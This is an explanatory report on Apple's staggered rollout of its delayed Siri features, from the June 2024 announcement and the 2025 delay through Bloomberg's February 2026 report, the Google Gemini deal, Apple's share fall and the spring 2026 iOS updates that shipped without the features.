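# Apple's staggered Siri rollout across iOS 26.4, iOS 26.5 and iOS 27

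## What Apple promised for Siri in 2024 and how iOS updates work

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple introduced in 2011 and builds into the iPhone and its other products. For most of its history it handled short, routine requests, such as setting a timer or placing a call. In June 2024 Apple announced a more capable version that could use a person's own data, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. Nine months later the company said the work would take longer than expected. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported a further delay, from the iOS 26.4 update in March to later updates in May and September. The spring updates included none of the three features, which reached the public on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, in a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI that Apple released as a beta.

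### The yearly iOS cycle

iOS is the iPhone's operating system. Apple brings out one major version a year, usually in September alongside new iPhones, and previews it in June at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). The version numbers ran in sequence up to iOS 18, which came out in 2024. Apple then began naming each version after the year ahead, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.5 beta arrives with no Gemini-powered AI features* (2026), so the 2025 version is iOS 26 and the 2026 version is iOS 27. There was never an iOS 19, though people writing in early 2025 naturally expected one.

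Apple issues point releases, such as iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5, between one September and the next. They fix faults and let Apple deliver features that it showed in June but had not finished by September. The ".4" update normally arrives in March. BGR's *We Might Have To Wait Until March 2026 For Siri's AI Upgrade* (2025) gives release dates of 5 March 2024 for iOS 17.4 and 31 March 2025 for iOS 18.4. In a staged release, Apple ships the parts of an announced product in successive updates, as it did with the first Apple Intelligence features across iOS 18.1 to 18.4.

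Apple tests each iOS version through internal builds, developer betas and public betas before releasing it to customers. Only Apple employees use internal builds, so outsiders learn about them from leaks and from reporters' sources, who are usually anonymous. Developer betas let people who write apps test them against the coming version. Apple calls the last of these betas a release candidate, and it is typically the final test version before the customer release. Access to these betas cost $99 a year until Apple added a free tier in 2023, according to AppleInsider's *It wasn't a mistake — Apple betas are now free*. Public betas of a new major version usually follow in July and tend to be more stable than the first developer betas. Apple's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that anyone with an Apple Account can join the public beta programme for free, although members may receive different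 software from developers.

Anyone with a spare iPhone can look for a feature in a developer beta, but a report that the feature works in an internal build depends on the reporter's sources. The 2026 cycle began as usual. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June, made it available to developers the same day and promised it to users "later this year".

### The June 2024 announcement

The new Siri features were part of Apple Intelligence, the generative AI tools Apple introduced on 10 June 2024 (Apple, 2024). Much of the rest, such as rewriting text or making images, did not involve Siri. Some easier changes to Siri, including typed requests and a new design, arrived during the iOS 18 cycle, but three capabilities did not.

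The first was personal context, Siri's ability to answer from a user's own messages, mail, photos, files and calendar. Apple's example was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" Siri would find the flight details and compare them with live tracking to give an arrival time. John Gruber's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (Daring Fireball, 2025) explains why this is difficult. Siri has to search private mail and messages, work out that the question is about the current trip and not a flight from 2019, and look up that flight's status. It has to get this right every time, because someone may be driving to the airport based on the answer.

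On-screen awareness means Siri can understand and act on what is on the screen. In Apple's example, a friend texts a new address, and the recipient says "Add this address to his contact card." Siri needs to know what is on the screen to tell what "this" and "his" refer to. Apple said the feature would extend to more apps over time.

In-app actions are tasks that Siri carries out inside Apple's or other companies' apps. Apple promised hundreds of them and gave the example "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." They depend on App Intents, a programming framework that developers use to make their apps' actions and content available to the system. The barbecue request also shows how the three features overlap, since Siri must find the right photos before it can send them. Shipping one feature without the others would therefore be awkward.

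Apple was much vaguer about dates. It said Apple Intelligence would arrive in beta that autumn, in US English, on the iPhone 15 Pro models and on recent iPads and Macs. "Some features" would follow "over the course of the next year", but Apple did not say which ones or give any of the three Siri capabilities its own date. The body of the announcement said Siri "will be able to" take new actions in apps, but a picture caption said it "can now" do so.

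Apple had left out the dates, but Mark Gurman of Bloomberg wrote in July 2024 that the full new Siri should arrive with iOS 18.4 in spring 2025, after beta testing from January, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Experience With Apple Intelligence Likely to Debut in Spring 2025*. Apple advertised the features with the iPhone 16 from September 2024 and pulled the advertisements after the delay of March 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). In May 2026, Apple reached a proposed $250 million settlement over claims of false advertising without admitting wrongdoing, according to Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026).

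### The delay of March 2025

On 7 March 2025, Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy sent Gruber a short statement. It listed what Siri had gained in the previous six months and acknowledged that the "more personalized Siri" features would take longer than Apple had thought. "We anticipate rolling them out in the coming year," Apple said. The statement mentioned personal context and actions within and across apps, but not on-screen awareness.

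"The coming year" could mean the rest of 2025, the next twelve months or some other period. BGR took it as a promise for 2025. Gruber argued that Apple counts in product years, which begin at WWDC in June. The developer betas of iOS 18.4 were already out without the features, which ruled out that update. If Apple had expected to ship them in iOS 18.5 or 18.6, it would still have met its original schedule and had no reason to announce a delay. Gruber concluded that Apple had moved them to the next cycle, which became iOS 26.

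Apple settled part of the question in June 2025, when software engineering head Craig Federighi and marketing head Greg Joswiak gave a joint interview to TechRadar and Tom's Guide just after the WWDC keynote. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) reported confirmation that "in the coming year" meant 2026, and 9to5Mac attributed the confirmation to Joswiak. Gruber's product year and Apple's calendar year overlap from January to June 2026, so a spring release would have satisfied both, but a September 2026 release satisfies only the calendar year.

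Federighi also explained what had gone wrong. According to TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025), Apple had been developing two versions of the underlying design. The first, V1, was working shortly before the 2024 conference, and the videos shown there came from it. Apple thought it could deliver that version "by December, and if not, we figured by spring". Engineers spent months trying to make it work better across more apps and in searches of personal data, but it never reached the quality Apple wanted. In spring 2025 the company decided to move to V2, which handled all of Siri in one consistent way.

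Citing unnamed people inside Apple, Bloomberg had reported in June 2025 that the features failed to work properly a third of the time. Deccan Chronicle ran the report in full as *Apple Targets March 2026 for Release of Delayed Siri AI Upgrade*. In iOS 18, an older system handled common tasks such as timers and calls, while a newer one handled the upgraded features, and joining the two produced bugs. Engineering staff blamed marketing for overselling the features, and marketing staff replied that they had relied on the engineers' timelines. Bloomberg wrote that Siri had to be rebuilt entirely, but Federighi denied that V2 was a fresh start and described V1 as roughly half of it. He had an obvious interest in making the lost year look productive, but the two accounts are close on the technical cause. Apple had used a new design for only part of Siri, and the result was not reliable enough to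 ship.

### A public promise of 2026 and an internal target of March

After this experience Apple stopped giving dates. Federighi told his interviewers that V2 was running inside the company, but not yet well enough, and that Apple would name a date only when it was ready to release the software as a beta. Apple more or less did that a year later, when it announced Siri AI and released the first developer beta on the same day.

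The more precise date of March 2026 comes from the same June 2025 Bloomberg report, and Apple never promised it publicly. Bloomberg reported that the Siri team had set an internal target of spring 2026 and planned to ship the features in iOS 26.4. Apple had not fixed a day, and Bloomberg's sources warned that new problems could still change the schedule. When asked for comment, Apple said it had not announced exact timing and repeated the phrase "coming year".

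Apple's earlier missed targets gave some reason for caution. According to Bloomberg, Apple first planned to have the features ready in autumn 2024 with the new iPhones. It then moved them to iOS 18.4, then to iOS 18.5 in May 2025, and finally postponed them without setting a new date. Apple told customers about only the last of these changes.

Press coverage tended to conflate Apple's public promise with its internal target. On an earnings call on 30 October 2025, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said of the more personalized Siri that "we expect to release it next year". MacRumors' *Apple CEO Tim Cook Says Revamped Siri on Track to Launch* (2025) reported the remark in the same sentence as an expected debut in iOS 26.4 in March or April. In the quoted remark, Cook committed Apple to 2026 but not to a particular update. If the features missed March, Apple would miss its reported target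 but still have nine months to keep its public promise.

### The agreement with Google

Apple also changed the technology behind Siri. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, Apple's language models, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple said it had evaluated the options and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. The companies said the new models would help power "a more personalized Siri coming this year", again without naming a version of iOS.

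The phrase "based on" did not make clear whether iPhone owners would in effect be talking to Google's assistant. Apple executives addressed this at a press talk after the WWDC keynote in June 2026. Federighi said Apple did not use the models that Google offers its own customers, Google's app code, or Google Search as a source of knowledge. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple trained four of the five new models on proprietary data and then refined them with outputs from Gemini's most advanced models. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) identified this as distillation, a technique in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is less clear how much of Gemini went into the fifth and largest model, because Subramanya said only that its quality was similar to Gemini's best, according to the remarks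 reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

Two of the five models run on the device. Apple says the smaller one has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger one has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so that it fits in the memory of Apple's newest hardware. The other three run on servers, and one of them is for images. Apple's graders compared the main server model with its 2025 predecessor and preferred the new model's answers on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the old one's on 8.7 percent. The gap is large even though Apple graded its own models, and it may explain why Apple wanted Siri to use the new ones.

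### Private Cloud Compute

A phone cannot run the largest models, so Siri sends harder requests to a server. When Siri uses personal context, those requests may contain someone's mail or messages, which the server must process unencrypted to answer. This rules out the end-to-end encryption used by iMessage, where Apple only passes along data it cannot read. Apple built Private Cloud Compute to try to come close to that protection.

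Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple's servers handle a request from a device. The device sends the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It first checks the servers' certificates and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, not the machines that direct traffic in the data centre. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, which makes it hard for an attacker to single out one person's requests. The server computes the answer, sends it back and deletes the data. It has no remote login that Apple's staff could use to look inside, and no general-purpose log that might retain personal data.

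Apple provides a way to check its promise to delete data. It publishes the software that its servers run so that outside researchers can inspect it, and a device will not send anything to a server whose software is not in a public log. Users still have to trust the hardware, where the keys and certificates originate. Apple says an outside observer monitors its checks on the machines before they enter service.

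At first all of this ran on Apple's chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's cloud to run the largest of the new models, which needs Nvidia processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the privacy requirements remain the same, that Apple keeps complete control of the software, and that its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. The full set of protections was not in place on the first day, and Apple said it would phase them in over the summer, while the new Siri was still in testing.

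## Bloomberg's report of 11 February 2026 and Apple's reply

In early February 2026, people who followed Apple closely expected to try the new Siri features within weeks. Apple released iOS 26.3 on 11 February, and Bloomberg had already reported that the first beta of iOS 26.4 was expected in the week of 23 February, according to M.G. Siegler's *Apple Cannot Be Sirious* (2026). On the afternoon of the 11th, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that testing had run into problems and that some of the features might miss the March update.

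Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) is time-stamped 7:53 p.m. UTC, or 2:53 p.m. in New York. Other outlets republished the full text as Gurman's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*. That text describes how Apple's shares reacted to the news, so Bloomberg must have published a first version somewhat earlier.

Gurman's main claim was that Apple had planned the features for iOS 26.4 but was "now working to spread them out over future versions". Apple was "possibly postponing some features", he wrote, to "at least" the May update, iOS 26.5, and to September's iOS 27. He hedged further by adding that the situation was fluid and Apple's plans might change again. The wording also varied between versions of the story. Both Siegler and *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed*, Michael Tsai's round-up of reactions, quote it as "at least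 some features", which allows for all of them being delayed. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

### What the report rested on

Most of the report came from people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because Apple's deliberations were private. Gurman did not say how many there were or what jobs they held, but some had evidently used the software, since he attributed particular complaints to employees testing iOS 26.5. According to these people, the March target still stood in January, and in the weeks before the report Apple still planned to unveil the features in February. Executives had long insisted that features announced in June 2024 should not slip past spring 2026. But as recently as late 2025, the new Siri ran so slowly that some people working on the project believed Apple would have to delay it by months.

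Gurman also reported that internal builds of iOS 26.5 included a notice about the addition of some Siri enhancements and a setting that let employees turn on a "preview" of personal context. These details are more reliable than a source's opinion about a schedule because the presence of a setting is a matter of fact, but nobody outside Apple could install the builds to check.

The rest was Gurman's inference, which he generally marked with words such as "implying" and "suggests". Apple had told engineers in the days before the report to test the new Siri features on iOS 26.5, and he inferred that the features might have moved back by at least one release. He took the preview switch as a sign that Apple was considering warning customers that the first version was incomplete or might not work reliably, much as it does with beta versions of iOS. He also noted that Apple had tested two further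 additions, a web search tool and an image generator, in both iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5, and inferred from this that some of the new Siri features could still arrive in March.

These readings are reasonable but uncertain. A company working on two consecutive updates at once will normally include unfinished features in the later one, even if it still hopes to release them in the earlier one. Gurman himself took the presence of web search in both versions as a sign that it might still be on time. The preview switch could have been meant only for employees. The order to test on iOS 26.5 and the testers' complaints together made a stronger case for a delay, since Apple would have had less reason to move the work if the features had been running well.

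### The faults that testers found

Testers generally complained that Siri did not always process queries properly or took too long to handle them. They also reported problems with accuracy. One bug caused Siri to cut people off when they spoke too quickly, and Siri had trouble with complex queries that needed longer processing. Employees said that iOS 26.5 included early support for the delayed features, but that it did not always work reliably.

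The new Siri also sometimes handed requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle with Apple's own technology. Siri has been able to consult ChatGPT since late 2024, mainly for general questions outside its own abilities. Needless handoffs would be a particular problem for requests that rely on personal context, because ChatGPT has no access to the messages and mail on someone's iPhone and so could not say when their mother's flight lands.

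Bloomberg had reported in June 2025 that the earlier version failed a third of the time, but Gurman gave no such figure in February, so it is hard to judge how bad the software was. "Doesn't always" could mean one failure in five or one in a hundred. The variety of the faults is more informative. Cutting off a fast speaker is a speech-handling problem, sending a request to ChatGPT unnecessarily is a problem with choosing which system should answer, and slow replies to complex queries probably have other causes. Apple was therefore unlikely to fix everything with a single repair in the few weeks before March.

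### Linwood and the privacy explanation

Gurman described the revamped Siri as "built on an entirely new architecture dubbed Linwood". The name had first appeared in Bloomberg's reporting the previous summer. In August 2025 Apple was developing two versions of the new Siri, Linwood with its own models and Glenwood with outside technology, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* (2025). Apple was still comparing the two, although Google had already started training a model that could run on Apple's servers.

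AppleInsider described Linwood at the time as a project to rebuild Siri's "brain" around large language models from the Apple Foundation Models team. The models would interpret what the user said, handle complex queries and keep track of a conversation. Apple also wanted them to use personal data in their answers. Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset team, oversaw both projects.

Linwood was meant to avoid combining old and new systems, which had made the first attempt fail. At a staff meeting in August 2025, Craig Federighi told employees that the "end-to-end revamp" had produced the results Apple needed and would allow "a much bigger upgrade" than the one it had announced, according to MacRumors' *LLM Siri*. Bloomberg's sources said the software was painfully slow a few months later. Both accounts can be true, since a design can be sound long before it is fast enough to ship,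 but Federighi was also trying to reassure staff while competitors were hiring Apple's AI engineers.

By February 2026, Linwood and Glenwood were no longer clearly distinct. Gurman wrote that Linwood relied on Apple Foundation Models, which were now incorporating technology from Google's Gemini team. Apple had apparently kept the architecture it designed for its own models and added outside technology to the models themselves.

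Siegler suspected that this change had caused some of the trouble. Apple and Google had announced their agreement only a month earlier, and Siegler found it odd that the first results were due so soon, because swapping models could break many small things. This is a plausible cause of some of the faults, but it cannot easily explain all of them, since personal context was already unreliable in the first version, long before Apple turned to Gemini.

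Gurman offered a different explanation for the slow progress on personal context, writing that "one reason" it "may be taking longer" was Apple's strict stance on privacy. He cited a staff meeting the week before, where Federighi said that the industry's standard practice was to send a user's question to a server where the company could log it, see it and use it for training. Apple, he said, instead kept requests on the device or sent them to servers that protect privacy, and trained its models on licensed information and synthetic data, which is made to resemble real data.

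Federighi was explaining a principle, and Gurman linked it to the delay without quoting anything from Federighi that did so. The link makes some sense, because a company that doesn't collect real requests has fewer examples of how people phrase questions about their own mail, and fewer records of where its assistant goes wrong. Privacy rules might explain why the work was hard, but they would not make Siri cut off a fast speaker. Apple also had the same rules when it set the March target, so they do not explain why the schedule changed in February.

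### Which features might slip

Gurman did not give every feature a status. The table sets out what he reported about each one.

| Feature | Reported state in February 2026 | Release mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | "Especially likely to slip"; "preview" switch in internal builds | iOS 26.5 builds; no firm date |
| In-app actions, most advanced commands | Running behind; early support unreliable | iOS 26.5 builds; no firm date |
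| In-app actions, simpler commands | No separate status | None |
| On-screen awareness | Named as part of the 2024 announcement; no separate status | None |
| Web search | In tests of iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5 | Possibly still iOS 26.4 |
| Image generation | In tests of both updates; "finicky" | Possibly still iOS 26.4 |
| Chatbot version of Siri, code-named Campo | Separate project in development | iOS 27 |

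Gurman's example of personal context was asking Siri to search old text messages for a podcast that a friend had shared and play it immediately. His example of advanced in-app actions was a single command to find an image, edit it and send it to a contact. Both requests involve several steps, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If Siri finds the wrong photo, for example, it will edit and send that photo.

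Gurman named web search and image generation as candidates for March. Apple had not announced either for Siri, and neither was among the three capabilities it had promised in June 2024. Apple could therefore have shipped "some of the new Siri features" in March without delivering anything customers had been waiting for since 2024. Gurman also did not say that any feature from the 2024 announcement would definitely arrive in iOS 27. The only project he firmly tied to that version was Campo, which was to use Google's servers and a more advanced Gemini model.

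### How "possibly" became a schedule

Other writers repeated the report within hours, and some of them dropped its hedges. Sparks (2026), in *Good Grief!, Siri*, wrote that the features planned for iOS 26.4 "are being pushed back", and continued: "Some to iOS 26.5 in May. Some to iOS 27 in September." Sparks left out "possibly" and "at least", and turned two versions that Gurman had mentioned as possible destinations into a timetable with some of the features assigned to each.

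In *Apple’s impending upgrade to Siri has run into issues*, Bithrey kept the word "reportedly" but wrote that Apple "has decided" to spread the updates over several months. Gurman had written that Apple was working on doing so. A summary at the top of Bithrey's article said the rollout would start with iOS 26.5 in May and continue with iOS 27 in September, which ruled out the March release that Gurman had expressly left open for some features. Bithrey also wrote that personal context "may be removed owing to strict privacy laws". Gurman had written only that Apple's own privacy policy might have slowed the work, and had not mentioned any law or removal.

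Gurman's sentence put two versions and two months side by side, and a reader in a hurry would naturally take them for the two stages of a plan. MacRumors avoided this reading in *Apple Confirms Revamped Siri is Still Coming in 2026* (2026), which reported that the features "could be pushed" to iOS 26.5 or iOS 27 and that one or two might still appear in iOS 26.4.

John Gruber of Daring Fireball also went further than Gurman, but he gave reasons. Gruber (2026) first noted that Gurman's reporting a year earlier on the delays to personalized Siri had turned out to be "exactly right". He then argued that features due in iOS 26.4 ought to be in good shape inside Apple by mid-February, and that if they were in bad shape, it was very hard to see how they could make that update.

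Gruber was nearly as doubtful about iOS 26.5, because a May release would come close to WWDC in June, when Apple's message to customers and developers turns to the next major version. He didn't say so, but his argument suggests a launch in iOS 27, since Apple would gain little by releasing its most important software feature in May and then presenting a new version of iOS a few weeks later. His doubt about May rests mainly on Apple's public calendar, so it depends much less than his doubt about March on Gurman's sources being right about the builds.

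### Apple's statement to CNBC

Apple had declined to comment to Bloomberg, but it responded to CNBC the next day, as its shares were falling. Jennifer Elias of CNBC reported that "Apple told CNBC it is still on track to launch in 2026", which Matthew Cassinelli quoted in his post on the story. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* credited the confirmation to Elias's colleague Steve Kovach. 9to5Mac wrote that Apple was "seemingly" responding to the falling share price, and MacRumors stated this as fact.

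Apple's statement is consistent with Gurman's report. He had written that Apple might miss an internal March target, and Apple replied that it would keep its public promise to release the features in 2026. Even if every feature had slipped to September, the latest release date in his report, Apple would have kept that promise. Gurman also noted that Apple had never announced a more specific date than the year. 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple had neither confirmed nor denied the reported internal delays.

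Apple could have made the same statement whether Gurman was right or wrong, so it was almost no help in judging his report. It would have counted against him only if he had predicted a slip into 2027. Apple did not mention iOS 26.4 or say whether all three capabilities would arrive together. Its failure to defend the March date was weak evidence of a delay, because Apple had refused to confirm any such date since June 2025, when the features were supposedly on schedule.

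The reply started an argument over whether Siri was late at all. MacRumors sided with Apple, arguing that there was "no actual delay yet" because the company had never publicly given a date more specific than 2026, and so had until December. One critic in Tsai's round-up disagreed, noting that Apple had advertised the features as coming in 2024, and that companies plan and delay internal products all the time, whether or not they have given customers a date. The critic's argument is stronger, because although Apple had not broken its 2025 promise, it made that promise only because it had failed to keep an earlier one.

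### The fall in Apple's shares

Apple's shares had risen by as much as 2.4 percent on 11 February before the report came out. At 2:52 p.m. in New York they stood at $276.71, up 1.1 percent, and Bloomberg wrote that they had given up some of their gains on the news. They closed at $275.50, up roughly 0.7 percent. The next day they fell by $13.77, or 5 percent, to $261.73, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). CNBC's headline called it the stock's worst day since April.

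9to5Mac linked the fall to Gurman's report, but investors also had other bad news about Apple. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, had written to Tim Cook about Apple News, the company's news app. In its announcement, the FTC cited reports that the app boosted left-wing sources and suppressed right-wing ones, and warned that Apple could be violating the FTC Act if it misrepresented the service or broke its own terms. Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) is time-stamped 5:07 p.m. in New York, about an hour after trading ended on the 11th, so most investors could first react to the letter on the 12th. CNBC's headline named both the FTC and Siri, as did MacRumors in its account of the fall.

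A third cause was unrelated to Siri or Apple News. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had warned that higher memory prices would hurt its profit margins, and its shares fell 12.3 percent. Briefing.com wrote that the warning weighed on other hardware companies, including Dell, which fell 9.1 percent, and Apple. Briefing.com's account of the day did not mention Siri. Apple buys a lot of memory for its iPhones and Macs, so the connection is plausible.

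The S&P 500 index of large US companies also lost 1.6 percent, and the Nasdaq composite lost 2 percent. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) attributed the sell-off to fears about which companies AI would harm. Technology companies in the S&P 500 fell 2.7 percent, which could account for a little over half of Apple's fall. This comparison is rough, because Apple is so large that its own fall pulled the group down.

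The timing is another reason for doubt. Investors had more than an hour on the 11th to react to the Siri report alone, and in that time the shares lost at most 1.7 percentage points, the gap between the day's high and the close. Some investors may have needed the evening to react, and nobody can divide the 5 percent fall precisely among its causes. But the shares fell much more on the day of the other bad news than on the day of the report. They kept falling on Friday the 13th, and TechSpot put the loss over the two days at nearly 7 percent.

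### Siegler on the leaks

Siegler, who used to report Apple scoops for a living, argued that Apple's main problem was that it could not fix Siri, but that it also could not stop people from leaking its plans. Apple had promised only that the new Siri would arrive in 2026, Siegler wrote, so in February it would normally still have had plenty of time. But Gurman's reports had led "the entire market" to expect the features in iOS 26.4, so Apple took the blame for missing a date it had never announced. Without the leaks, in Siegler's view, hardly anyone outside the company would have known anything was wrong.

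Cassinelli's experience supports this account of where the March date came from. He wrote that the rumours about the iOS 26.4 beta "became accepted as fact – even to me, to be honest". Siegler also thought that leaks had left Apple little choice but to announce that it had picked Google, because everyone already knew it was comparing outside models. In his view, Apple had to do this even though it amounted to admitting that it could not fix Siri alone.

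In an update on 13 February, Siegler cited the 5 percent fall and the statement to CNBC as further evidence of the harm. The statement fits his argument because Apple was repeating the promise he had said the leaks obscured. The share price is weaker evidence, for the reasons above, and Siegler himself mentioned the news about regulators.

The leaks explain why people expected Siri in March, but people were impatient for it because Apple had presented the features at WWDC in 2024 and advertised them before they were ready. Apple also let the March date circulate for eight months without confirming or denying it. It may have had good reasons for its silence, since denying one rumoured date invites questions about the next, but the silence left Gurman's sources as the only guide to the schedule.

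## The plan to release Siri in parts, and the spring updates without it

Apple had been upgrading Siri in parts long before February 2026. It added small improvements throughout iOS 18, and in January 2026 Bloomberg reported that two new versions of Siri were due that year. Only the February plan would have split up the three features Apple had promised in 2024. Apple did not carry out that plan, and the spring updates arrived without any of the three features.

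### Siri's piecemeal changes in iOS 18

Apple said from the start that it would release Apple Intelligence gradually. On 9 September, Apple (2024) announced that the first features would arrive the next month with iOS 18.1 and that more would follow "in the coming months". Apple (2024) called the features in that update the "first set" when it released them on 28 October. Further features and languages were to arrive in stages between iOS 18.2 and iOS 18.4, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Widely Available This Week With First Apple Intelligence Features* (2024).

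In iOS 18.1, Siri's appearance changed much more than its abilities. It gained a glowing light around the screen, and people could double-tap the bottom of the display to type a request. Siri also gained information about Apple's products, handled stumbles in speech better, and kept better track of context between requests. Ryan Christoffel listed these changes in 9to5Mac's *The ‘new era’ for Siri will be even messier than we thought* (2024) and concluded that the "new era" Apple had advertised had "just barely" begun.

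The ChatGPT connection came next, in iOS 18.2 in December. Users could send a request straight to ChatGPT by starting with "Ask ChatGPT". Christoffel expected personal context, on-screen awareness and in-app actions to arrive together in iOS 18.4 the following spring. By November 2024, Gurman had also reported that Apple was working on another version of Siri, built on a large language model, which would probably reach customers in spring 2026. Readers of the news could therefore expect four rounds of changes to Siri in about 18 months.

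Apple was doing the easy parts first. A new look and a link to another company's chatbot did not require Siri to search anyone's mail, so Apple could release them while it worked on the rest. The drawback was that the features left for last, which were then delayed, had caused the most excitement in 2024, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). The article also pointed out that Siri's use of personal information was what had made Apple Intelligence stand out from its rivals.

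### Two new versions planned for 2026

In January 2026, Gurman reported a two-step plan in *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot*. iOS 26.4 would bring the features announced in 2024 and better web search but keep Siri's existing interface. In September, iOS 27 would replace that interface with a chatbot code-named Campos (Campo in Gurman's February report). Matthew Cassinelli titled a post about the plan *Apple's Two-Phase AI Rollout*.

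Gurman wrote on X that the chatbot and the delayed upgrade "are both coming and they are separate," as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Releasing Two New Siri; iOS 26.4 & iOS 27* (2026).

The two versions would also use different models. Gurman reported that the spring version would use a 1.2-trillion-parameter model developed by Google and running on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The chatbot would use a more capable model comparable to Gemini 3, and the companies were discussing whether to run it on Google's servers. Apple would probably have had to tune and test Siri on one model for March, then repeat much of that work on another for September.

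The plan still looked firm at the end of January. Gurman repeated it in a new report, relayed by MacRumors' *Apple Still Preparing Two New Versions of Siri as Some Employees Leave* (2026), and called the chatbot "significantly more capable" than the spring version. The same report said that at least four AI researchers had left, as had Stuart Bowers, one of the most senior executives working on Siri, who had gone to Google DeepMind. On 6 February, five days before Bloomberg reported the new problems, MacRumors' *Why Apple's iOS 26.4 Siri Upgrade Will Be Bigger Than Originally Promised* (2026) still described a March version that would be closer to Gemini than the existing Siri was, but would have no long-term memory and could not hold a back-and-forth conversation.

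David Sparks, a former lawyer who writes about Apple products, wrote in MacSparky's *This Is the Year Apple Has to Deliver on Siri* (2026) that two fundamentally different versions of Siri a few months apart did not inspire confidence. The first sounded to him like something Apple had cobbled together so it could say it had kept its promises. "I'd almost prefer they skipped it entirely," he wrote, so that Apple could put all its effort into the chatbot. Apple did skip the separate spring version, though Sparks could not have known in January that the software was in trouble.

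### Whether periodic release was Apple's policy

Under the January plan, all of the 2024 features would arrive in iOS 26.4, and the chatbot would be an addition. In February, Gurman reported that Apple was working to spread the 2024 features over future versions, possibly iOS 26.5 and iOS 27. This was the first reported plan to divide them. Earlier schedules had moved them as a group, from iOS 18.4 to the 2026 cycle and then to iOS 26.4.

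Apple said in 2024 that it would release Apple Intelligence as a whole gradually, but it never announced a gradual release for these three features. The February plan was a contingency that Gurman's sources described while the schedule was still changing. Cult of Mac's *That Siri upgrade coming in iOS 26.4* also treated it as a contingency, saying in a heading that the upgrade "might come in stages" and reminding readers that Apple had not publicly confirmed when any particular feature would ship.

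The word "periodically" comes from Reece Bithrey, who covered Gurman's report for The Shortcut. Bithrey wrote that Apple "now wishes to roll out upgrades to its voice assistant periodically", and the subheading described the company as "now targeting a periodic release". Later in the article, Bithrey referred more cautiously to the "potential for a more periodic rollout". Gurman did not use the word in the February report, and Apple did not use it in its statement to CNBC the next day.

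Gurman described engineers who had run out of time for March and were looking for later updates that might include the unfinished work. There is no sign that Apple would have wanted to split the release if the software had been ready. Calling the release "periodic" wrongly suggests that Apple chose regular instalments as the best way to deliver Siri.

### What the spring updates contained

The first beta of iOS 26.4 was available to developers and public testers by 17 February, about a week earlier than Bloomberg had expected. MacRumors found no new Siri features in it (*iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features*, 2026), but thought they might still appear in a later 26.4 beta or in iOS 26.5.

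Apple released iOS 26.4 to customers on 24 March without the promised Siri features. TechRepublic's *Apple Releases iOS 26.4* (2026), published the next day, counted 13 notable changes and described the Siri overhaul as "on hold". The update did include a new AI feature, Playlist Playground, which turns a written description into a list of songs. This is far easier than the tasks Apple had promised for Siri, and a poor choice of song does little harm.

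Less than a week later, on 30 March, Apple released the first beta of iOS 26.5. This update seemed more likely to include the new Siri, since Apple's engineers had been testing it on internal builds of iOS 26.5. But MacRumors' *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* reported no sign of the features there either. Gurman's sources could still have been right about what they had tested, because the internal builds and the developer beta had different contents despite sharing a version number.

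MacRumors also wrote that employees had said the internal version contained all the features promised in 2024, and iDrop News' *Siri 2.0 Skips the First iOS 26.5 Beta* repeated this. Gurman had reported only "early support" for features that were running behind, which could mean anything from a nearly finished function to a switch that did little. Readers who relied on MacRumors or iDrop News would have thought that Apple had removed a complete set of features from iOS 26.5, which may never have had one.

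The release notes in Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* show what customers received. The table lists the main contents of each update from March onwards.

| Update | Release in 2026 | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.4 | 24 March | Playlist Playground, nearby concerts and offline song recognition in Apple's music features; eight emoji; better keyboard accuracy; separate payment methods for adults in a family group |
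| iOS 26.4.1 and 26.4.2 | Between March and May | Bug fixes; security fixes in the second |
| iOS 26.5 | 11 May | Encrypted RCS messages in beta; a Pride wallpaper; suggested places in Maps |
| iOS 26.5.1 and 26.5.2 | Between May and July | A fix for a charging fault on some recent iPhones; security fixes |
| iOS 26.6 | By late July | Bug and security fixes; preparation of the search index for iOS 27 |

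Apple's release notes list no new Siri feature for any of these updates. The notes leave out many small changes, so Siri may have had minor adjustments. But Apple listed a wallpaper and an orca emoji, so it would hardly have left out a feature that customers had been waiting for since 2024. The notes also don't mention web search or image generation, the two unannounced additions that Gurman thought might still arrive in March. iOS 26.4 did add image tools to Freeform, Apple's whiteboard app, but these were part of a paid package and unrelated to Siri.

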